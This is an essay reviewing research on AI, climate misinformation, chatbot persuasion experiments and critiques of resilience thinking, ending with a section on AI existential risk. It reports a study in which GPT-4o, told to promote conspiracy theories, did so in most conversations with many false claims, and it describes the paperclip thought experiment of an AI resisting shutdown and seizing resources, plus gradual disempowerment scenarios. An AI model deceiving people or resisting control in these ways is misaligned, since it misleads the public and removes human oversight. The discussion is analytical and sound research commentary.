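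According to Globaia, only one of the 23 capacities directly addresses technological autonomy. That capacity is the ability to choose which innovations deserve support and which would deepen a trap. The researchers took the capacities from lists published in 2003 and 2014, well before generative AI spread, so the gap may reflect the age of the lists more than a lack of remedies. Regular manual drills, contracts that let a customer change suppliers and rules that let a regulator pause a system could make automation easier to leave.

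## AI and climate misinformation

Researchers in Stockholm worry that AI will spread false claims about the climate and so weaken the public agreement that climate policy needs. That agreement has to last for decades because governments must keep cutting emissions through many elections. Regulators need the same kind of agreement to pause a harmful system, since they can do so only if enough people agree that it is doing harm. The researchers also include disinformation in their list of Anthropocene traps.

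In *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation*, a brief for a Nobel Prize summit in Washington, Galaz, Metzler and colleagues (2023) distinguish misinformation, which is wrong by mistake, from disinformation, which is deliberately false or misleading. They argue that generative AI makes false material cheap to produce and easy to tailor to particular readers, and that recommender systems then spread whatever gets the strongest reactions. In their account, some people come to believe the false claims, while others lose trust in science or get the impression that most of the public opposes climate action. This makes it harder for governments to act and slows environmental policy. There is good evidence for the first steps of this argument but little for the last ones.

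### Cheap text and personal letters

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3, already an old model, could write a tweet within seconds dismissing any link between climate change and Australia's bushfires. That April, the monitoring company NewsGuard identified 49 websites in seven languages that looked like news sites but appeared to be AI-generated. False material has very likely become easier to produce.

Spreading climate misinformation was never very expensive, even without AI. Galaz and his co-authors concede that a campaign can push a hashtag by copying and pasting the same short text. But software that detects bots often looks for identical messages. With AI, a handful of people can word one claim in a thousand different ways, which can get past the software and make them look like a crowd.

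There is some evidence that tailoring messages to their readers makes them more persuasive. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites research in which personalization increased persuasion and GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent. The paper's own test of 2,000 AI-written claims used simulated readers, which are a risky substitute for people. The review *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI easily persuaded simulated people but hardly changed how real people behaved.

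Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested personal messages on 1,654 American parents. Some parents read a factual report on two possible versions of 2050, one with little climate action and one with much more. Others read the same content in AI-generated letters written as if from a stranger living in 2050, or from their own child, whose name, age and location they had supplied. The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the child were no more effective than letters from the stranger.

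One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers counted only parents who had read about both futures, which left 659 in the report group and 480 in the group that read their child's letters. If the groups began at about the same size, more parents gave up on the letters, and those who stayed may already have differed from the parents in the report group. The experiment also used honest messages and gave every group the same facts. A campaign that told each reader a different frightening story about heating bills might have more success.

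### What recommender systems amplify

People comment on and share posts that make them angry or afraid. A recommender system designed to increase engagement then shows those posts to more people, who react in turn. The Stockholm brief illustrates this with the online campaign against a diet that scientists published in *The Lancet* early in 2019. The diet included less meat and dairy and was meant to be good for both people and the planet. Opponents had started organizing under the hashtag #yes2meat weeks before publication. On Twitter, they reached 26 million people, slightly more than the 25 million reached by academics and others explaining the science, even though the opponents had far fewer followers.

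Galaz and colleagues think Twitter's amplification probably helped the campaign. This is reasonable, but the campaigners may also have posted more or had more eager supporters. Most of the accounts belonged to people, so the campaign is better evidence of what amplification can do than of what AI adds. The brief's evidence on bots is also mixed. In the researchers' own work on climate discussions, automated accounts amplified messages both for and against climate action, so their net effect on opinion is hard to guess.

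Amplification could do harm even if nobody believed any false claims. People with strong opinions post more, so a loud minority can look like a majority. Suppose 70 people in a village of 100 want a wind farm and 30 oppose it. If a tenth of the supporters and half of the opponents each post once about it, there are 7 posts in favor and 15 against. About 68% of the posts then oppose a project that 70% of the villagers want. If someone adds 14 AI-run accounts that each post once against the wind farm, the figure rises to 81%. Uneven posting by the villagers causes most of this distortion, but the added posts might still turn an already nervous local politician against the project.

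A similar misperception exists in the United States, where people systematically underestimate public support for ambitious climate policies. The brief attributes this partly to biased and incorrect media reporting. This is one of the better-supported steps in the argument, although the research behind it came out in 2022, before most people had used generative AI. The misperception may also be one of the easier problems to correct, since an opinion poll costs little and people can accept the result without changing their minds about the climate.

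### Asking a chatbot about the environment

People also ask AI for information directly. Schäfer and colleagues cite a seven-country survey in which 62% of ChatGPT users had used it for questions about science by 2024.

In an early test, Hamish van der Ven and others asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that the chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions. They emphasized what governments should do, played down the role of businesses and investors, and largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven worried that people who read such answers uncritically would keep supporting ineffective efforts.

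An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a reader with a narrow idea of what is possible. Whether that makes it biased depends on what a balanced answer would contain, and people disagree about that. An economist who thinks a carbon tax would achieve most of the necessary emissions cuts might find the emphasis on governments about right.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 newer models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same 17 questions about environmental attitudes that a national survey had put to 2,552 people in Germany. Nineteen models scored as greener than the average German in both their expressed concern and their views on environmental issues, and only four scored lower on both. But most models put the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide at 50 to 200 euros, well below the 300 euros that the German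 Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, uses for climate damage.

These scores measure attitudes rather than accuracy. When Kunkel and colleagues added a line in which the user claimed an identity, such as being a company's chief financial officer, the answers shifted toward the views one might expect from that person. A committed environmentalist and a committed opponent of climate policy could therefore ask the same model the same question and both feel that the answer confirmed their views.

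A worse failure would be false balance, in which a model presents settled science as one opinion among several because the user doubts it. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found that none of three small open models retreated to false balance across 135,000 answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution. When a user voiced strong doubts about climate change, Meta's Llama used almost three times as much language affirming the scientific consensus. But in a five-turn conversation that ended in conspiracy theories, its statements of basic climate facts weakened while its corrections of myths grew firmer. Its rebuttals of vaccine myths also weakened slightly when the user was skeptical. These models are much smaller and older than the chatbots most people use now, so the result is mainly a reason to test longer conversations.

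### Can a conversation change someone's mind?

In an early experiment with GPT-3, people who doubted human-caused climate change disliked talking to the chatbot but were more supportive of the scientific consensus afterward, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 responded to those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

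The effects on climate skepticism have faded faster. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) compares two earlier experiments in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less skeptical. About 36% of the effect remained after a month in one experiment, and none remained after two weeks in the other. Schäfer and colleagues note that few studies compare AI with a message from a person under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the AI.

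The conversations seem to work mostly because they contain evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points on average when the AI was not instructed to persuade and only offered relevant facts and counterarguments. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The effect was much weaker only when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument. But people may not learn to judge claims for themselves, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in that skill.

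If evidence persuades people, invented evidence might work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told an AI to argue either for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale of 0 to 100, in three of their four experiments.

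| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary version | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The ordinary model's safeguards made almost no difference. The model promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, and about 23% of the checkable claims it made for the theory were false. One participant's confidence that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its own falsehoods. Corrections generally worked well, and in the first two experiments they left people less convinced than they had been at the start.

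Other findings were more reassuring. A simple instruction to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by about two thirds and barely reduced the beneficial effect. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Conversations that argued against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts people wrote afterward, while those that promoted one had little effect on the posts.

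An accuracy rule might protect people less well in debates over climate policy. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how disinformation has shifted toward exaggerating how climate action will affect people's lives. Someone can make heat pumps sound ruinous with true stories about the worst installations. Even in the experiment with the accuracy rule, belief in the conspiracy theories rose by 4.6 points.

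Changing individual minds also does not necessarily change public opinion much. If one adult in 50 has a conversation that raises their belief in a false claim by 12 points, average belief among adults rises by 0.24 points. If the effect fades at the slower of the rates seen in the two climate experiments, less than 0.09 points will remain after a month. A propagandist would gain little from this unless people had such conversations every week with a chatbot they trusted.

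Changing people's beliefs also doesn't reliably increase their support for policy. Remshard and colleagues divided 1,201 Americans who were worried about the climate into four groups. Those who talked with a chatbot that had climate data and instructions to personalize its advice became better at ranking which actions cut emissions most, compared with people who had no help. They also expressed stronger intentions to take effective steps than people who had searched the web, but their support for climate policies was no higher than in any other group. The participants already supported such policies strongly, which left little room for an increase, but the parents who read letters from the future didn't change their views on policy either.

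### Is the supply of falsehood really the problem?

Skeptics can use all this to argue that AI will matter much less than the brief suggests. False climate claims were plentiful long before generative AI, and people who wanted them could already find more than they had time to read. If attention is the limit, doubling the supply has little effect. Readers also consider who is making a claim and whether it fits what they already know.

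Politics may matter more than the quantity or quality of the text. The political scientist Michael Tesler argued in 2017 that political elites drive public doubts about climate change, though not about evolution. On this view, a party leader who calls climate science a hoax will do more damage than a million anonymous posts, and a leader who changes position can undo much of that damage. The Stockholm brief accepts much of this argument, describing misinformation as largely a symptom of deeper problems, such as hostility between political groups and declining trust in democratic institutions. It also concedes that in 2023 it was too early to tell whether AI would allow persuasion on a large scale.

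A supporter of the brief could reply that people may stop trusting accurate information without believing any particular falsehood. DeSmog's *The ABCs of AI and Environmental Misinformation* (2024) reports that researchers had found GPT-fabricated papers on Google Scholar, some of them about the environment. Galaz told the site that such fake science was "a slow process of eroding the very basics of any kind of conversation". Galaz and colleagues repeat the concern in their 2025 report, though it is generally hopeful about AI in research. Once readers know that some papers are fake, they have an excuse to dismiss any paper they dislike, as a lake manager could dismiss a warning about phosphorus without finding a flaw in it.

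This reply identifies a harm that persuasion experiments would miss. The fake papers exist, but the fall in public trust is still a forecast in both accounts. The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest a different danger, that people may trust chatbots too much. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and it rose more when the AI had promoted the conspiracy theory. They also rated the misleading AI as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

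The skeptics who blame elites for opposition to climate policy are probably right that AI is not its main cause. But AI can still do harm, because those elites can use it too. An oil company or political party already has an audience and a reason to mislead it, and can use AI to find out more cheaply which messages work.

### When misinformation becomes a systemic risk

A false claim that delays a wind farm becomes part of a systemic risk if the delay makes later delays more likely. For example, a government might put off flood defenses and emissions cuts because it thinks voters oppose them. Floods would then do more damage, and people who lost their homes might blame the authorities and become more willing to believe that officials and scientists are lying. That would make the next climate law harder to pass. Schön and colleagues include such effects on the information ecosystem among the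 seven mechanisms they think amplify environmental harm.

The same could happen between countries. Climate treaties depend on each government believing that the others will keep their promises. If one government weakens its targets because it misjudges its voters, politicians elsewhere have a better argument for weakening theirs. Earth-system governance would suffer even in countries where the original falsehood never spread.

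The strength of the loop matters more than the size of the first delay. Suppose each year of delay leads to *g* more years through damage and distrust. The total delay from one lost year is then 1/(1 − *g*) years, the same formula as for cascading failures. If *g* is 0.2, the total is 1.25 years, and if *g* is 0.8, it is five years. If AI then adds 0.05 to *g* by making distrust easier to exploit, the total delay grows by about a month in the weak loop and by a year and eight months in the strong one. AI could therefore add a lot of delay even if it is a minor cause of distrust, but only where the loop was already strong.

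The loop may also run in the opposite direction. A flood may persuade people that scientists were right and lead them to demand action. In that case *g* is negative, and the damage shortens the delay. At −0.5, for example, an initial delay of one year shrinks to eight months. Which response prevails probably depends on whether people trusted their government before the flood and on how well it helped them afterward.

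None of the studies described here measured this loop. The experiments followed people for two months at most, while the loop would take years to complete. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* treats a long history of false climate narratives as having influenced policy, but says only that repeating them may do so again. Galaz and his co-authors called in 2023 for better ways to study how algorithms, misinformation and opinion affect one another. To estimate *g*, researchers would have to track trust, exposure to false claims and votes on climate policy in the same places before and after disasters, and compare those places with similar ones that had no disaster.

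Governments can weaken the loop before that estimate is available, and they can start with something other than AI. In the simplest version, *g* is the product of the strengths of three links, from delay to damage, from damage to distrust, and from distrust to further delay. If *g* is 0.8, halving any one of them cuts the total delay from five years to one year and eight months. Prompt and honest help after a flood might halve the second link, even if the false posts continued.

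## Objections to resilience thinking

Resilience researchers often recommend remedies such as prompt help after a flood. Critics object that too much of this advice is about coping with floods and too little is about the people whose decisions made the floods worse. This is one of several objections to resilience thinking, most of which are older than the research on AI. If these objections are right about resilience in general, they could also undermine the claims about AI that depend on it.

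### A word with too many meanings

Ecologists, engineers, psychologists and city planners all use the word "resilience", often to mean different things. *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience* (Brand and Jax, 2007) reviewed the definitions in sustainability science and found a tension between the original ecological concept, which describes how a system behaves, and a newer, vaguer one that also implies how it ought to behave. Klein and two colleagues had complained in 2003 that the definition was "so broad as to render it almost meaningless".

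Vague claims about resilience are hard to prove wrong. An observer can attribute a fishery's survival to resilience and its collapse to a lack of it. Some of the field's advice has the same weakness. The Stockholm Resilience Centre recommends redundancy but warns that too much of it in management organizations can lead to power struggles and conflicting rules. This is sensible, but it allows an explanation for every outcome, since a fishery's failure can be blamed on too little redundancy if one agency managed it and on too much if five did.

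One defense is that a loose term, which Brand and Jax call a "boundary object", helps people from different fields start a conversation. A stronger reply is to make each claim precise before testing it. In *Is resilience a normative concept?*, Thorén and Olsson (2017) call a system *S* resilient if it can absorb a disturbance *D* while keeping a property *I*. Specifying *S*, *D* and *I* produces a claim that could turn out to be false.

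The statement that AI makes farming less resilient does not specify *D* or *I*. For example, *S* could be the farms in one district, *D* a drought that comes about once in 20 years, and *I* a harvest of at least 70% of normal. Before the next drought, researchers could record how many farms in each of 50 districts follow the same advisory app. If the districts with the most users then reached the 70% threshold as often as otherwise similar districts with fewer users, the claim would be wrong for that kind of drought. It might still be right for a crop disease, but its supporters would have to say so in advance.

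Few of the AI analyses are this specific. The loss of resilience that Galaz and his co-authors described in 2021 was a general warning, and the hidden harm in the "masking" phase of the Anthropocene traps is even harder to test for. The research on similar models and cheating agents is more testable because it produced measurements that could have come out differently. Some of the apparent similarity between models did shrink when researchers changed the baseline.

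### What the usual measures miss

*Integrating diversity and agency into social-ecological resilience metrics* (Hirata Sanches, Quiñones and colleagues, 2025) collects 312 measures of resilience from 36 review articles and sorts them into six groups. The largest group, 35% of the total, tracks how far a system's performance falls after a disturbance and how quickly it recovers. In a separate sample of 72 simulation studies, 67% of the measures were of this kind.

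For example, if a drought cuts a region's harvest by 40% and yields then recover steadily over four years, the region loses a total of 80% of one year's harvest. If irrigation software limited the drop to 20% and the recovery to two years, the loss would be 20%. By this measure, the software would make the region four times as resilient.

That would be a benefit, but it is mostly what Holling called engineering resilience. The figure doesn't show how much worse a drought would have to be to empty the aquifer, or whether one disease could now destroy a crop that every farm grows. An AI company could report it honestly even as the region became more fragile.

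Resilience researchers themselves also regard diversity and agency (people's ability to make decisions and act on them) as essential. Yet only 14% of the measures in the simulation studies included diversity, and only 5% included agency. In the review articles, Hirata Sanches and colleagues found no example of either in the two groups of measures that came from ecology, one of which consists of early warning signals like those tested on lakes. This is partly self-criticism, since several members of the team work at the Stockholm Resilience Centre or the Beijer Institute.

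They suggest including more of both, for example by analyzing networks or measuring the range of options open to people. They divide diversity into variety, balance and disparity. A region that grows ten kinds of wheat has variety, but if one kind covers 91% of the land, the balance is poor. If all ten are closely related, disparity is also low.

They ask whether a measure of agency captures what people are able to do. On a farm that uses AI, this could mean counting the ways to spray a field if the usual software stopped working. A farmer with two other suppliers nearby and a working manual sprayer has three. If the suppliers merge and the sprayer rusts beyond use, the farmer has one, even though the harvest figures have not changed. This count is crude, but it would show a loss of agency years before a failure did.

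### Power and conflict

Some social scientists object that resilience researchers describe how societies recover from shocks as an ecologist would describe a forest recovering from fire, without asking who makes the decisions. In a society, a few people may decide and many others live with the results. Cote and Nightingale made an influential version of this criticism in 2012. Hirata Sanches and colleagues cite them, among others, for the view that explaining how people respond to change requires knowing their history, their motives and the power structures that limit them.

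Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) describes how Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist tried to test the charge by reviewing 183 papers on resilience from 2011 and 2012, when the criticism was at its strongest. A third of the papers treated adaptation as something people deliberately plan or organize, and Hahn concluded that it was incorrect to say the field assumed harmony and consensus.

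The review shows that resilience researchers don't always ignore conflict, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that they usually do. Hahn and Nykvist also searched 798 papers from 2001 to 2015 and found the word "power" in the title, abstract or keywords of only 44, or less than 6%. They noted that the absolute number was rising, but a growing field will produce more papers on most subjects. The search would also have counted a paper on electric power and missed one about landlords who controlled a village's wells if it didn't use the word.

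Better evidence comes from studies that focus on people. Katrina Brown and other social scientists have pushed the field in this direction since about 2010. Hirata Sanches and colleagues describe an early example, in which Bohle and others studied how the food system in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, copes with drought. They argued that the city depended heavily on informal street vendors, who would not appear in a model that tracked only tons of rice. They also argued that a plan to make the city's food supply more resilient should begin with the vendors' well-being and freedom to work.

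The AI analyses vary in how well they identify who benefits from AI and who makes decisions about it. The 2021 paper by Galaz and his co-authors distinguished large firms and rich countries from smallholders, and *Dark Machines* criticizes the industry directly. Schön and colleagues made concentrated power one of the basic conditions in their framework. The Stockholm report on AI in research, which Google DeepMind helped to fund and write, excluded how companies should use AI, so it had less occasion to address who would control the technology.

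The objection applies most strongly to the theory of Anthropocene traps. The theory compares societies to animals trapped by their own instincts, such as seabirds that swallow plastic, but this comparison leaves out parties that profit from the trap. When a water company comes to depend on control software, the vendor profits and may resist any attempt to leave. The study's "conflict" mechanism covers parties that would each lose by changing alone, but not a party that would lose even if everyone changed together. Adding such parties would make the theory more realistic and yield the prediction that dependence lasts longest where vendors have the most influence over their customers' decisions.

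### Coping instead of prevention

Critics also argue that governments like resilience because it lets them ask people to adapt to dangers instead of removing the causes. Walker and Cooper (2011), in *Genealogies of resilience*, trace this appeal to a resemblance between Holling and Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who championed free markets. In the early 1970s both men doubted that experts could predict or control a complex system. Hayek concluded that governments should not try to plan an economy, while Holling wanted managers to admit their ignorance, keep their options open and prepare for surprises.

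Holling's early work studied forests and fisheries, but he and his colleagues later described ecosystems, companies and whole societies as passing through the same cycle of growth, stability, collapse and renewal. Walker and Cooper think this made crises look natural and so discouraged people from asking who had caused them. They also argue that Hayek's influence had made policymakers receptive to such ideas, although Holling never cited Hayek.

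Walker and Cooper's main example is American security policy. The 2007 *National Strategy for Homeland Security* told Americans to "accept a certain level of risk as a permanent condition", and treated terrorism, epidemics and hurricanes as threats that nobody could fully prevent. Walker and Cooper also criticize the Stockholm Resilience Centre for helping to bring resilience thinking into international development. They fear that aid agencies now expect poor people to survive shocks rather than to become as well off as people in rich countries.

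Similarly, the political scientist Jonathan Joseph argued in a 2013 article that resilience policy is presented as being about systems but in practice stresses individual responsibility, especially in English-speaking countries. Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, extended this argument to international aid and intervention. McKeown, in *A social theory of resilience*, adds that resilience thinking does not explain why some groups are more vulnerable than others.

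Resilience researchers reply that adapting is only part of what they recommend. *Resilience Thinking* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) gives equal weight to "transformability", which covers replacing a harmful system with a different one. Holling also addressed a cause in his original complaint about fisheries, when he blamed the managers' own pursuit of a constant catch.

The historical argument also has a weakness, because an idea can suit a government without being false, and the same idea can suit opposite policies. Walker and Cooper themselves describe how Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, compared banks to an ecosystem to argue for reforming how regulators handle financial risk. Hayek had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar premises.

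For AI, the criticism applies more to the remedies than to the diagnosis. In a hypothetical case, a faulty update could disable the irrigation controllers on 1,000 farms. Each farmer could buy a simple backup for $1,000 a year, which would cost $1 million in total, or the supplier could test each update on a few farms first for $100,000 a year. Advising farmers to become more resilient leads to the first solution, which costs ten times as much and makes farmers pay for a problem they did not cause. Making the supplier legally liable for the damage would encourage the second. Some farmers might still want a backup, because it would also help if a storm cut their internet connection.

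The Stockholm researchers generally do address causes. Galaz has called for legal and economic measures, and the report with Google DeepMind recommends compulsory environmental impact assessments. But manual drills, spare pumps and mixed crops mostly require effort from a system's users, and a government could easily adopt those proposals and drop the ones that would cost technology companies money.

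### Resilience of what, and for whom

Suppose severe storms keep hitting a coastal village until its people move inland. Thorén and Olsson point out that an observer could call this adaptation, and so a sign of resilience, or could call it the collapse of the village. The facts are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on whether the observer defines the village by its people or its location.

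Thorén and Olsson classify resilience as a descriptive concept. In its basic sense, it is more like "small", which only describes the world, than "good", which gives a person a reason to act. Values enter when someone chooses *I*, the property that has to persist. This choice is seldom controversial for a tennis ball, which counts as resilient if its shell doesn't break, but it can be very controversial for a city. In a study of New Orleans and Hurricane Katrina, Burton listed 130 variables that might be linked to resilience and found data on 98. Thorén and Olsson note that the resulting picture of a resilient New Orleans has young, healthy, well-educated residents who speak English and own a house and a car. A city could move toward that picture by driving out its poorer residents.

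A harmful system can be resilient. Hirata Sanches and colleagues observe that if a poor community falls back into poverty after each aid program, its poverty is resilient by many ecological definitions. Development specialists would say that the community lacks resilience. Hahn and Nykvist suggest that researchers avoid the word "desirable" unless they say whose wishes they mean or which standard they are using, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

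The same reasoning applies to an AI company's dominance. Suppose one company supplies the irrigation software for 900 of a region's 1,000 farms. It has data centers in three countries, several chip suppliers and enough cash to survive a bad year. Resilience researchers recommend this kind of redundancy and response diversity. The company's customers cannot easily transfer their records, so most of them stay when a cheaper competitor appears. The table shows how the answer could change depending on the question asked.

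| System | Disturbance | What has to persist | Is it resilient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's market | A cheaper competitor | A share of at least 80% | Yes |
| The region's harvest | A one-year drought | At least 90% of a normal harvest | Yes, if the software saves enough water |
| The farmers' independence | The company doubles its price | Farmers' ability to switch within a season | No |

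So an AI company's dominance can be resilient, and measures that make the company more reliable may strengthen that dominance. Requiring the company to add another data center would protect the harvest from an outage but might also make the company harder to challenge. A rule letting farmers take their records to a competitor would weaken the company's dominance without making the software less reliable. Real AI companies' dominance will often be less secure than in this example, because people can switch chatbots in minutes, whereas a farmer may keep a new sprayer for ten years.

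These objections rule out some careless versions of the AI analyses but don't refute the analyses as a whole. A claim that AI threatens "the resilience of the food system" could refer to the total supply of food, the survival of small farms or the profits of the largest traders, and AI might strengthen one while weakening another.

### Thresholds that do not appear in the data

The field's standard example is a lake that turns from clear to murky, and planetary boundaries are partly an attempt to keep the Earth away from similar shifts. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) challenged both the idea of such shifts and the use of planetary boundaries. They examined 36 meta-analyses, which combined many earlier studies of how ecosystems respond to environmental pressures. In 23, the size of the response changed as the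 pressure grew. But the data did not show clear thresholds, and they concluded that "safe operating spaces", the zones inside planetary boundaries, are "unlikely to be quantifiable".

However, combined data can hide real thresholds. Suppose 100 lakes each turn murky abruptly, but at different levels of phosphorus input, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 grams per square meter a year. Ten are murky at an input of 0.6 grams, 50 at 1.0 and 90 at 1.4, so the average rises in a straight line even though each lake changes abruptly. At 1.0 grams, the lakes should still form two clusters, one clear and one murky, but only if the measurements are precise enough. If the measurements within each group follow a bell curve, the clusters merge once the standard deviation reaches half the gap between the group averages.

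The result is therefore weak evidence that thresholds do not exist, but better evidence that managers cannot identify them from combined data. That is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to give software a safe limit. Some limits need no threshold, since a government can decide how much damage it will accept. In a 2021 reply to critics, Hillebrand and colleagues objected that powerful interests influence such decisions and that people tend toward the maximum a limit allows.

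Software could make that attraction stronger. If more fertilizer means more grain, a program that maximizes yield with phosphorus input capped at 1.0 gram will usually set it at 1.0 gram, whereas a farmer who was unsure of the rules might have stayed well below the limit. If the lake's true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 grams, the lake has a one-in-two chance of turning murky at 1.0 gram, compared with one in eight at 0.85 grams.

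In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release on the study, Hillebrand warned that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up and forget what a healthy ecosystem used to look like. This warning supports part of the case about AI, since the weed seeds in the Arkansas trial accumulated without any threshold and the formula for correlated harvests does not need one. But the case loses some of its urgency if damage grows gradually and reverses when the pressure eases, because a government can then correct a mistake later with effort roughly proportionate to the damage, which it could not do past a threshold like the model lake's.

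### Which objections matter most for AI

The most serious objection is that resilience is a vague concept. The claims that AI is eroding resilience in general and that harm from automation is building up unseen deserve little weight until researchers name the system, the disturbance and the property that has to persist. The arguments about correlated decisions and cascades are mostly unaffected, because researchers can measure how closely harvests move together, or how many further failures each failure causes, without using the word "resilience".

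The theory of traps is meant to explain why people cannot leave a technology, but it neglects power and includes too little about who wants them to stay. This is a smaller problem in the work of Galaz and of Schön and colleagues, who discuss power but could say more about who makes each decision.

The other objections narrow the scope of the AI analyses. The fear that resilience policy shifts burdens onto ordinary people is a good reason to ask who should bear the burden of a remedy, but it does not make the danger less real. Asking "for whom" limits a claim to the people it describes. The missing thresholds mean that a warning of sudden and irreversible change needs evidence from the particular lake or fishery. If surveys showed a steady decline in the stock, an agency could still limit fish-finding software without proving that a collapse was near.

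## Slow degradation and sudden catastrophe

Many AI safety researchers worry less about gradual losses, such as a shrinking fish stock, than about a single event in which AI systems take control from people. Others think AI could do as much damage through smaller harms that weaken a society until a shock destroys it. The disagreement matters in practice because preventing a takeover next year requires very different work from keeping a food system resilient for decades.

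### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls sudden catastrophe a decisive risk and slow degradation an accumulative risk. Both are existential, meaning that they could lead to human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

The usual example of a decisive risk is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose only goal is to make paperclips. It resists being switched off and seizes the resources people need to live, because both help it make more paperclips. An accumulative risk instead comes from many AI systems causing smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

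Kasirzadeh compares the decisive and accumulative cases using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through connected parts, grows and pushes the whole system past a threshold. The parts include the economy, politics and the military. In the decisive case, one AI disturbs all of them, and each gain in computing power makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, each AI system disturbs only some of them. Society can repair the early damage, but it becomes less able to do so as disruptions pile up and worsen one another.

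She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or the authorities riot, and governments are too absorbed in their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

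The scenario shows how separate harms could compound, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier erosion contributed. A more convincing scenario would begin with a shock the world has already survived, such as the CrowdStrike outage, and explain why the world of 2040 could not survive it.

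Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread around the world, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic.

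### Losing influence without a collapse

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and others described a different slow path, gradual disempowerment, which needs neither a triggering event nor a collapse. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI deliberately sought power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

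*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how this would happen. AI would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material would change the culture and might exploit human weaknesses. The state would become an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation.

Part of the reasoning is that institutions have served people because the institutions needed them. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If taxes on AI companies replaced income tax, that government could close schools and lose little revenue. Voters might object, but their objections would carry less weight if AI also wrote most of the news and drafted most of the laws. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is skeptical of much of the theory but accepts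 that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes human labor unnecessary.

In resilience terms, the need for human labor is a slow variable. It could shrink for years while the economy grew, just as phosphorus builds up in a lake's sediment while the water stays clear. Kasirzadeh's account is closer to what happens to the lake, because it also ends in a sudden shift. Gradual disempowerment is more like an Anthropocene trap, in which the harm stays hidden until people can no longer escape.

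*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) blurs the difference between gradual harm that ends in a sudden catastrophe and gradual harm that does not. It defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, as disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event brings catastrophe. However, its main example is an economy in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live, which requires no critical event. The difference matters because an agency that watched only for signs of collapse could miss the loss of human influence in a rich and stable country.

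Jedlička mainly criticizes both accounts for describing people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would stop working. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit says much about who would resist, or how.

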